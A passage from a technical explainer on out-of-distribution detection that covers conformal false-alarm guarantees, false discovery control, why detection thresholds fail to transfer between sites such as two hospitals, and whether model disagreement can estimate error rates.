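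Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this distribution on real images. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they computed the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured the actual rate on all the other photographs. The 53 rates varied around 10% much as the formula predicts.

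A developer who wants more assurance can use a stricter threshold. With 199 calibration inputs, flagging only at $p \leq 0.03$ changes the distribution of the false-alarm rate to Beta(6, 194). The rate is then at most 5% for about 94% of calibration sets. Its average falls to 3%, but the detector will usually miss more OOD inputs.

This adjustment covers one threshold chosen in advance. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) adjust the p-values so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most $t$ for every threshold $t$ at once. The developer chooses $\delta$. They call this guarantee calibration-conditional validity.

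Novello and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to benchmark results, since a published AUROC is also estimated from a limited number of ID images. When they raised the false-alarm rates used to compute the AUROC enough to be 99% sure of not underestimating them, the AUROC fell by roughly one to two points. For maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 with near OOD images, it fell from 87.7% to 86.6%. The best detectors on such benchmarks often differ by less than this correction.

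### No guarantee about misses

The proof uses only ID inputs, so the guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet the guarantee and still miss about 95% of OOD inputs.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show that the miss rate at a single threshold can vary widely between datasets. They used ODIN with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to flag 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The detector missed 4.3% of images from a reduced version of ImageNet, 11.4% of scene images from LSUN, and 50.9% of house numbers from SVHN.

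They also chose the threshold using CIFAR-100 images as example OOD data. ODIN then missed only 17% of the house numbers but flagged 19.6% of ordinary images. Example OOD data can help a developer decide how many false alarms to tolerate, but the resulting miss rate applies only to inputs like those examples.

### Conformal p-values from equivariance error

*iDECODe*, the 2022 method from Kaur and colleagues, computes conformal p-values from the equivariance error described earlier. For images, the procedure is as follows:

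1. Train a network on part of the ID training data to predict the transformation applied to an image. The transformations in the main experiments combine rescaling, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small random shifts of the four corners.
2. For each calibration image, draw several random transformations and add up the squared errors in the network's predictions.
3. Score the new image in the same way, with its own random transformations.
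4. Compute the conformal p-value and flag the image if it is below the chosen limit $\varepsilon$.

With $m$ transformations $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and a network $M$, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert M(g_j(x)) - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $g_j$ in the second term stands for the numbers that describe the transformation. Kaur and colleagues sum several errors because an unfamiliar image might behave like a familiar one under a single transformation, but is less likely to do so under many.

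The transformations have to come from the same random distribution for every image. If the calibration images received mild distortions and the new image received a severe one, the new image's score could be higher for that reason alone. Kaur and colleagues prove that independent draws from one distribution keep the scores exchangeable, so the probability of flagging an ID image is at most $\varepsilon$.

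This is the average guarantee described above, and their experiment tests it as an average. They drew 1,000 calibration images from a pool of 5,000, repeated this five times and varied $\varepsilon$ from 5% to 50%. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on average.

The p-value falls as the score rises, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as the score does and does not improve detection. With one transformation, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from LSUN was 79.5% for both the raw score and the p-value. Using more transformations improved detection, as the table shows for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

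| OOD images | AUROC, 1 transformation | AUROC, 20 transformations | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | OOD images caught at 10% false alarms, 20 transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.9% | 96.5% | 87.9% | 97% |
| LSUN | 79.5% | 87.9% | 89.9% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 82.2% | 89.6% | 87.3% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 51% |
| Places365 | 96.9% | 100.0% | 83.5% | 100% |

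On CIFAR-100 and LSUN, maximum softmax probability had the higher AUROC even when the transformation-based method used 20 transformations. Its results elsewhere may understate what an ordinary classifier can do, because Kaur and colleagues trained only a small classifier on the fixed internal features of their transformation-predicting network, rather than a full one. The small classifier correctly classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

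The best choice of transformations depended on the OOD data. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the distortions with rotations alone, still using five transformations per image, the AUROC rose from 78.0% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 100.0% to 88.2% on Places365. The limit on false alarms is the same for both sets, so it doesn't help a developer without OOD data choose between them.

In the audio experiments, the score is the squared difference between a classifier's outputs for a recording and for a copy of it with some time segments or frequencies masked. Kaur and colleagues divided 20 kinds of sound into four groups and treated each group in turn as familiar. With 20 transformations, the AUROC ranged from 56% to 66% and averaged 60%, compared with 55% for maximum softmax probability.

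Disagreement was a weak signal for the audio classifiers, and each classifier also had only 75 calibration recordings, 15 for each of its five sounds. For a random sample of that size and a 5% target, the Beta formula gives a false-alarm rate between about 1% and 9%.

### Testing many inputs at once

A 5% false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, about 50 of the detector's 59 alarms were false. A clinic with limited staff may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the false-alarm rate.

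In statistics, FDR stands for false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Kaur and colleagues use FDR for "false detection rate", meaning the false-alarm rate, so their "bounded FDR" does not limit the share of alarms that are false.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

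$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{kq}{m}$$

where $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose ten photographs have these p-values and the clinic accepts a $q$ of 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 to 10 | 0.15 or more | 0.05 to 0.10 | no |

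A fixed threshold of 0.05 would have flagged the fourth photograph too.

Conformal p-values complicate this procedure because they all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all new inputs tend to be low too. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence, on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the joint distribution of the p-values to bound the actual share of false alarms, not just its average.

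Large batches require large calibration sets. With 10,000 inputs and a $q$ of 10%, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00001, but 9,999 calibration inputs cannot produce a p-value below 0.0001. The procedure then flags nothing unless at least ten inputs score higher than every calibration input. It also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, which may not suit a clinic that must respond to each photograph as it arrives.

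Some other procedures fail because the p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues consider large batches that contain no outliers and have three times as many inputs as the calibration set. A Fisher's test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of these batches does so on 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or higher. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected test that restores the 5% rate on average.

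### Calibrating a combined score

Combining several signals can also make a threshold unreliable. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, control false alarms for a combined score using ID data alone. Their score comes from a generative model rather than from disagreement. The model normally turns random noise into images, and the method runs it in reverse to turn each image into noise. For a familiar image, the resulting values should look like independent draws from a normal distribution. One test checks the shape of the distribution and another looks for patterns among the values.

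The method converts each of the two test results to a percentile among calibration images and uses the higher percentile as its score. Flagging images that score above the 95th percentile would cause too many false alarms, because an ordinary image has two chances to exceed it. If the tests were independent, the false alarm rate would be $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%.

Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration set in half. They use the first half to compute the percentiles for each test and the second to set a threshold for the combined score. For a calibration set of size $n$, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

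$$\text{false-alarm rate} \leq \alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

This bound is loose. With 5,000 calibration images, a 5% target and a $\delta$ of 10%, it guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most about 18%. Reducing the extra terms to one percentage point would take nearly 900,000 calibration images. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false-alarm rate followed the target closely.

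The ranking argument gives a much tighter result for the same split. The second half of the calibration set is not used to build the score, so a conformal p-value computed from its 2,500 images has an average false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Apart from the effect of ties, the Beta formula implies that the rate for a particular calibration set would rarely exceed 6%. A developer could calibrate TriScore the same way, using one set of ordinary images to put its three components on a common scale and another to set the threshold.

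Detection again depended on the OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the AUROC was 95% for house numbers and 67% for photographs of celebrities. Bomatter and colleagues' formula for the miss rate assumes a specific mathematical relationship between the ID and OOD distributions, which a developer could not verify without OOD data.

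## Does a threshold set on one dataset hold on another?

A threshold set on one dataset often does not hold on another, because it keeps its intended false-alarm rate only if ordinary inputs produce the same distribution of scores as the calibration set. A new camera, patient group or writing style can change the scores even if the model's answers stay correct.

### One threshold in two hospitals

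Suppose Hospital A scores each skin photograph by the JS divergence between a classifier's outputs for the photograph and its mirror image. It sets the threshold at 0.06 because 95% of its ordinary photographs score below that, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Hospital B uses the same classifier and threshold but a different camera. Only 80% of its ordinary photographs score below 0.06, so its false-alarm rate is 20%, and its doctors have to review 200 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs instead of 50.

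The camera's effect on each photograph may be modest. In the toy model of disagreement, a photograph with a gap of 3 between its two highest raw outputs has a 0.13% chance of changing label when the transformation adds noise of size 1. If a new camera raises the noise to 1.5, the chance rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as high. Thresholds for rare alarms are this sensitive because they lie in the tail of the score distribution.

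The AUROC could be the same at both hospitals, because raising every score at a hospital by the same amount does not change how its photographs rank.

### Tests on new data

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in software that screens prompts sent to language models. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated harmless prompts. One detector, MTK, then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

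MTK does not measure disagreement across transformations, and few studies have tested scores that measure it across datasets. The closest test is the multiple-choice experiment by Xin and colleagues described earlier. They set a threshold on human-written questions, and it missed its target by two to five percentage points when a language model reworded only the test questions.

*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) combines an image classifier's outputs over several transformations to produce a short list of possible classes. When fitted on ordinary ImageNet images and tested on corrupted ones, the method produced shorter lists than standard conformal prediction, and they contained the correct class as often. But this result only compares the two methods on the same corrupted images, where neither guarantees how often its lists contain the correct class.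 The method also pools the outputs instead of measuring how much they differ.

Gursoy and Mansard call TriScore's consistency component an empirical cue, not a guarantee of invariance, so a developer would need to check it again on new data. Kaur and colleagues, like Gursoy and Mansard, calibrated on images from the same source as their ordinary test images, so neither result shows whether a threshold would hold at Hospital B.

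A threshold also depends on which transformations are used. When Pokhrel and colleagues flipped endoscopy images, the average ViM score for OOD images rose from 6.70 to 9.41. A developer who adds a flip to an existing detector should therefore recompute its threshold, even if the images come from the same hospital.

For language models, *FLaG* (2026) tested detectors of false statements on four benchmarks. Semantic entropy did well on some datasets but was not the best on average. FLaG's own detector kept nearly the same AUROC when trained on one dataset and tested on another. This suggests that its ranking transfers, but the threshold might still need to change.

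### Seventeen datasets and seven detectors

Even with the right false-alarm rate on new data, a detector may miss most of the OOD inputs. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* with CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. A developer can use CLIP as a classifier without training it on the classes, by listing the class names and having the model pick the one that best matches the image.

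The audit covers seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, including satellite images, bird species and line drawings. The team measured FPR95 as ODIN defines it, which is the share of OOD images missed when 5% of ID images are falsely flagged. They reset the threshold for every dataset, so the audit tests whether a detector's ability to find OOD images transfers, not whether a fixed threshold does.

The table gives the miss rates, in percent, of the seven detectors, none of which compares transformed versions of an image.

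| Detector | What it uses | ImageNet-1K | Birds (CUB-200) | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | CIFAR-100 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | highest softmax probability | 68 | 77 | 98 | 87 | 63.7 | 98 |
| MCM | the same at a much higher temperature | 61 | 23 | 98 | 83 | 55.8 | 98 |
| GL-MCM | MCM plus parts of the image | 51 | 47 | 88 | 68 | 52.4 | 96 |
| MaxLogit | strength of the best match | 75 | 2 | 61 | 65 | 51.3 | 100 |
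| Energy | all the matches combined | 97 | 21 | 22 | 78 | 68.1 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | distance from typical ID features | 96 | 2 | 0 | 39 | 34.9 | 96 |
| NegLabel | matches with words outside the class list | 47 | 2 | 38 | 89 | 36.5 | 89 |

The mean and worst figures exclude one of the 17 datasets because some of its OOD images were derived from the dataset itself. Every detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. Random scores would miss 95%, and MCM did no better on satellite images. Mahalanobis had the lowest mean miss rate but missed 96% on ImageNet-1K, the dataset researchers use to develop most detectors for these models.

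Some of the failures may come from the test images, because for many datasets De la Jara and colleagues used a shared pool of OOD photographs without removing objects that were also on the ID list. Accepting a photograph of one of those objects could be correct. The five standard OpenOOD benchmarks in the audit (two versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST) are stricter about this overlap, but five of the seven detectors still exceeded 80% on them at least once. MaxLogit and GL-MCM reached at most 75% and 68%.

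The best detector also depends on the model. A separate comparison tested five detectors on three vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, and the best detector differed between models in 7 of 13 settings.

Ordinary classifiers show the same instability. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and no detector beat any other on all 16. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the classifier was trained on the full training set, but on only 3 when it was trained on a tenth of it.

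Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested different networks with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset. ASH-S, which removes weak internal activations and amplifies the rest, had an AUROC of 89.7% on ResNet-50 and 22.7% on a transformer. Its scaling formula works as intended only when activations cannot be negative, but the transformer's activations can be negative.

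### Why the best detector changes

De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two properties of the matches between an image and the class names. Level is the strength of the best match. Sharpness is the amount by which the best match exceeds the average match. In this invented example, the three class names are "cat", "dog" and "horse":

| Image | Matches | Level | Sharpness | Highest softmax probability |
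|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 35.7% |
| B | 0.20, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 35.7% |
| C | 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 33.7% |

Softmax gives A and B the same probabilities because adding a constant to every match has no effect on its output. MCM therefore cannot tell A from B. MaxLogit can, but it cannot tell A from C. With $K$ classes, a sharpness of $d$ and a temperature $T$ that is large compared with the differences between matches, the MCM score is approximately

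$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

Since $K$ and $T$ are the same for every image, MCM measures almost nothing but sharpness.

On ImageNet-1K, sharpness is useful because a familiar photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, while most very different images don't clearly match any. On the bird dataset, level separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, so MaxLogit, which uses level, misses 2% of the unfamiliar images, while MCM, which uses sharpness, misses 23%. Satellite images and line drawings don't match any one class name much better than the others even when they are ID, which explains why MCM fails on them.

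NegLabel also depends on its extra vocabulary. It compares the image with words unlike the class names, taken from WordNet, a large English dictionary database. Relative to MCM, this lowered the miss rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. The words it picked for each dataset overlapped by about 90%.

The number of classes also matters. When De la Jara and colleagues added ImageNet classes without changing anything else, MaxLogit did progressively worse relative to MCM. A clinic that adds diagnoses to its list should therefore retest its detector.

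The same reasoning applies to disagreement scores computed from softmax outputs. Like MCM, JS divergence does not depend on the overall level of the raw outputs, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a reason to expect its usefulness to vary between datasets, although the audit did not test this. TriScore's energy component can supply some of the missing information about level.

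### Taking the lowest percentile

De la Jara and colleagues propose a remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, that flags an image if any one of three signals is abnormal:

1. Compute the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 held-out ID images, with higher values for more familiar images.
2. Convert each of the three values for a new image to its percentile among those ID values.
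3. Take the lowest percentile as the new score.
4. Flag the image if that score is below a threshold set on another 1,000 ID images.

If an image is at the 60th, 2nd and 70th percentiles, its score is 2, the lowest of the three. The average, 44, would hide the abnormal signal. The second set of ID images is necessary because, as in the method of Bomatter and colleagues, combining signals gives each ordinary image several chances to look abnormal.

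Averaged over the five OpenOOD benchmarks, the guard lowered the miss rate at 5% false alarms from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors that use only the class names shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of detector mattered less. The improvement depended on the information in the signals, since MCM's miss rate rose to 54.1% when random noise replaced level and sharpness.

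A single misleading signal can override a good detector's score. With CLIP, the guard raised Energy's miss rate on satellite images from 16.8% to 24.1%. Across three versions of SigLIP2, it made MaxLogit slightly worse on average. De la Jara and colleagues developed the guard on smaller versions of the same five benchmarks, so the averages may overstate how well it works. A milder version, which keeps two thirds of the original score, reduced performance much less, but they chose that proportion after seeing where the full guard failed.

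### Inputs that have changed but are still valid

Hospital B's photographs show covariate shift, so whether flagging them is an error depends on what the hospital wants the detector to catch.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 existing detectors on such changes, using ImageNet as the reference and several datasets showing the same kinds of object. For ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way, the AUROC was between 54% and 59%. AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes were about as hard to detect. The best detector reached an AUROC of 87% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renderings.

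These figures allow a rough estimate of false alarms if the shifted images count as ID. Suppose that the scores for original and shifted images follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on the original images would then flag this share of the shifted images:

$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

| Shifted images | AUROC of ViM | Estimated false-alarm rate |
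|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 58% | 9% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and weather effects) | 76% | 26% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and sketches) | 87% | 48% |

By the same formula, the rise from 5% to 20% at Hospital B corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%. These figures are only illustrations, because real scores may not be normally distributed. They do show that when a score barely reacts to a small shift, its false-alarm rate stays fairly stable, but the score also gives little warning of a gradual change.

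Training a detector on examples of one shift helps it detect that shift, but helps less reliably with others. Gabetni and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of original and shifted images without labelling which were which. When trained with ImageNet-V2, it detected AI-generated images with an AUROC of 91.0% and corrupted images with 70.0%. When trained with corrupted images, it detected AI-generated images with an AUROC of 56.8%.

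Benchmarks differ in how they count these images. Gutbrod and colleagues report covariate-shifted ID images as a separate group, alongside near and far OOD. In one of their medical benchmarks, a detector called MDSEns separated that group from ordinary images with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 59.7% for ViM. MDSEns would be better for detecting a new device, but a hospital that considered those images valid would get a false alarm on almost every one.

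In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same corruptions, such as noise or blur, to ID and OOD images, and treat shifted images of known classes as ID. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on stored statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 50%. These detectors compare every image with the uncorrupted training data, so they also treat a blurred image of a known class as unusual.

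### Remedies and their assumptions

A developer can set the threshold at the mean score of ordinary inputs plus a multiple $\lambda$ of their standard deviation. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) does this to recognise counterfeit printed patterns, with $\lambda = 1$ in one of its tests. If the scores are normally distributed, $\lambda = 1$ wrongly flags 16% of ordinary inputs and $\lambda = 1.645$ wrongly flags 5%.

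Moving such a threshold to Hospital B requires the average and standard deviation of B's scores. It also assumes that the two hospitals' score distributions differ only in these two numbers. Setting $\lambda$ from a table for the normal distribution also assumes that both distributions are normal. Disagreement scores can be strongly skewed, since many images score close to zero. With an exponential distribution, $\lambda = 1.645$ gives 7% false alarms, and with an unfavourable shape the rate could reach 27%.

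**Percentile mapping.** Replacing scores with percentiles removes the assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it needs more ordinary inputs from Hospital B, especially if alarms are meant to be rare. It also assumes that the same percentile indicates the same degree of unfamiliarity at both hospitals. With a single score, mapping to B's percentiles is equivalent to choosing a new threshold there, while mapping to A's percentiles doesn't change which inputs raise an alarm. The method is most useful for combining several signals, as in the guard above.

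A developer who wants one threshold for every site can calibrate it on pooled data from all of them. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, chooses one threshold that gives at most 1% false alarms across its pooled datasets. It then calculates the threshold each dataset would have needed and reports the spread of the differences. A large spread suggests that one threshold may not suit every dataset, but the spread is in units of the score, so the false-alarm rate at each site would be easier to interpret.

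A stricter option is to use the threshold that the worst site requires. The table compares the options for the two hospitals, assuming that both have the same number of photographs, that scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that photographs of unknown diseases at Hospital A score on average two standard deviations above its ordinary photographs.

| Threshold | False alarms at A | False alarms at B | Unknown diseases caught at A |
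|---|---|---|---|
| Set at Hospital A | 5% | 20% | 64% |
| Pooled | 1.5% | 8.5% | 43% |
| Worst hospital | 0.7% | 5% | 33% |
| Separate for each hospital | 5% | 5% | 64% |

The pooled threshold meets the 5% target on average but not at either hospital, and it relies on future inputs coming from the same mixture of sites. The worst-hospital threshold relies on no future site being worse than those already tested, and its safety margin for Hospital B causes many more misses at Hospital A.

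**Weighted conformal methods.** These methods reuse Hospital A's calibration scores but give more weight to images that are more common at B. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ describe how likely each kind of ordinary image is at the two hospitals. For a new image $x$ with score $s$, the weighted p-value is

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s_i \geq s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

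Suppose hospitals A and B differ only in lighting. Dark photographs make up 10% of A's images and 60% of B's. At both hospitals, 32% of dark photographs and 2% of bright ones score above 0.06, so the false-alarm rate is 5% at A and 20% at B. Each dark calibration image gets a weight of 6 and each bright one a weight of 0.44. After weighting, 20% of A's calibration scores exceed 0.06, so the method reveals the higher false-alarm rate at B without any scores from B.

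The conformal guarantee holds at B if the weights are exact and every kind of image at B also occurs at A. But a developer has to estimate the weights, which is difficult for photographs. If B's camera produces images unlike any at A, no weighting of A's images can represent them. Uneven weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration set, in this example from 1,000 images to about 265.

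**Local recalibration.** Hospital B can instead compute a new threshold from its own ordinary photographs. This assumes the photographs are acceptable examples of normal use and that later ones will resemble them. In the prompt-screening experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on real users' harmless prompts, and its false-alarm rate on other such prompts was 3.2% to 5.4%.

The detector from Lee and colleagues recalibrates continuously. It keeps one running average of the internal features of images it classifies as familiar and another for those it classifies as OOD, then scores each new image by which average its features are closer to. On ImageNet, it improved AUROC over existing methods by at least 9 points on corrupted images and 5 points on clean ones.

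This approach assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images arrive together and form two distinct groups. Half the images in the main tests were OOD, but at a clinic where one photograph in a hundred shows an unknown disease, many batches would contain no OOD images. The procedure would still divide each batch in two, and could learn to separate easy familiar photographs from difficult familiar ones.

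A developer can also design a system to give no decision under conditions for which its threshold has not been calibrated. *Doctor Trigger* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when checking whether a circulating picture of a face matches the version a publisher released. If the picture has gone through a kind of processing for which the system has no calibration, the system returns "unavailable", whatever the scores. Hospital B could apply the same rule to cameras that the developer has not tested. The rule works only if the system can recognise the relevant change, for example from a reliable record of the camera model.

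### What recalibration can hide

Suppose Hospital B recalibrates and finds that 95% of its ordinary photographs score below 0.11. Setting the threshold at 0.11 returns the false-alarm rate to 5%. But the hospital has also redefined the shifted photographs as normal. A photograph of an unknown disease that scores 0.08 would have raised an alarm before but would not now.

If the new camera has made the classifier less accurate, the recalibrated alarm rate will not show it. Both hospitals now flag 5% of ordinary photographs, so the record no longer shows the rise to 20% that indicated a change. Recalibrating every month could hide a slow deterioration in the same way, because each month's photographs become the standard for the next.

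Unlabelled calibration photographs can also make the threshold too high, because some may show unknown diseases. If 2% do and all of those score very high, a threshold that flags the top 5% will flag only about 3% of the ordinary photographs instead of the 5% the hospital intended. The detector then misses more of the cases it is meant to find.

Hospital B can avoid much of this by keeping both thresholds. It can use the new one, 0.11, to choose which photographs a doctor reviews, and the old one, 0.06, to monitor its images as a whole. If nothing has changed, the old threshold should flag about 10 of 200 ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 3. If it flags 40, chance is very unlikely to explain it. Doctors can then check the diagnoses for a sample of photographs, including some that were not flagged, before the hospital accepts the new images as normal.

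## Can disagreement show how often a model is wrong?

Disagreement can give a rough estimate of how often a model is wrong, or a warning that its accuracy has dropped, but no method can guarantee that the estimate is accurate on new, unlabeled data. Hospital B's recalibrated threshold flags 5% of ordinary photographs whether or not the new camera has made the classifier less accurate. To find out whether it has, the hospital needs an error rate, such as the share of this month's 1,000 diagnoses that are wrong.

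A disagreement score that is too noisy to show whether a model is wrong about one photograph can still help estimate the model's error rate over many, because random errors in the score partly cancel out when averaged. Averaging does not remove an error that shifts the score in the same direction for every photograph.

### A probability of error from transformed copies

Some commercial classifiers return only their top answer, with no probability. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, estimate the missing probability by submitting randomly altered copies of an image. If a share $p_A$ of the copies get the same answer $A$ as the original, the estimated probability of $A$ is

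$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and $a$ is a constant fitted on labelled images. If 45 of 50 copies agree and $a$ is 1, the probability is 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of error.

The formula follows from the toy model of disagreement. The model gives a copy the same answer as the original with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, so if we know the noise $s$, we can calculate the gap $m$ from the share of copies that agree. With two classes, softmax turns that gap into a probability. The constant $a$ replaces $s$ and is the same for every image.

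A transformation affects some real images more than others. With $a = 1$, a familiar image with a gap of 3 and noise of 1 gets a probability of 95%, the same as its softmax confidence. An unfamiliar image with the same gap but noise of 3 gets 73%. Pitas and Arbel treat such differences as a source of error because they want to recover the softmax probability, but the lower probability would help detect OOD inputs.

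Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using 50 rotated copies of each image reduced this error from 6.3% to 2.8%, and the estimated probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 87.5%. On ImageNet, with only two rotated copies per image, the AUROC was between 58% and 66%. The baseline assigned 100% confidence to every answer, so these results don't show that copies improve on a classifier's own confidence where it is available.

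A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right 76% of the time can be well calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 76%. When Pitas and Arbel added random noise to CIFAR-100 images and used a noise curve learned on CIFAR-10, one network's calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.0%, but its AUROC also fell, from 71% to 54%, which is close to chance.

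Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, use the classifier's raw outputs:

1. Fit a standard calibration method on labelled, unaltered images. Temperature scaling, for example, chooses the temperature that makes the confidence most realistic.
2. Run the classifier on the new image and four copies with random flips, small rotations, zooms, brightness changes and warps.
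3. Average the five sets of raw outputs and apply the fitted calibration to the average.

Disagreement lowers the confidence by shrinking the average gap. If the gaps in favour of melanoma are 4, 3, 2, −1 and −3, the average is 1. At a temperature of 1, this gives a confidence of 73%, compared with 98% for the original alone, which has a gap of 4. As in the earlier three-class example, the average does not show whether the copies disagreed. Averaging can also replace a correct top answer with a wrong one. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) avoids this by adjusting only the confidence.

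Hekler and colleagues trained classifiers to tell melanomas from moles on images from Vienna, Queensland and Barcelona, then tested them on 830 images from New York. The table shows how accurate one network was on the images it classified with at least a minimum confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Temperature scaling alone | With four altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 71.5% of 794 images | 73.7% of 787 images |
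| 80% | 75.2% of 540 images | 78.7% of 540 images |
| 95% | 83.8% of 130 images | 85.7% of 119 images |

The copies helped at every level, but the probabilities were still too high for New York. Among answers with confidence above 95%, about 14% were wrong. A hospital that estimated its error rate by averaging such probabilities would underestimate it.

### Disagreement between two trained models

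Another approach leaves the input unchanged and compares two models. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice and found that the two networks disagreed on unlabelled test images about as often as a single network was wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets, but Jiang and colleagues found that it roughly held even when both networks were trained on the same images.

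The match is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 20% of images could disagree on anywhere from none of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if they never fail on the same image. These are the averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
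| Random starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble, meaning the collection of networks that repeated training would produce, is calibrated. Take all the photographs that 80% of the networks call melanoma and 20% call a mole. Calibration means that 80% of these photographs do show melanomas. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a photograph with probability

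$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$$

A single network's error rate is also 32%, because it misses 20% of the melanomas (80% of the photographs) and misjudges 80% of the moles (the other 20%). The same argument works for every level of agreement, so it holds for the whole dataset.

If a new camera changes the images so that only 60% of these photographs show melanomas, the networks still disagree on 32% of them, but their error rate rises to $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8$, or 44%.

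Jiang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement matches error on PACS, which shows seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In networks first trained on ImageNet, the two roughly matched for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

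### The circularity objection

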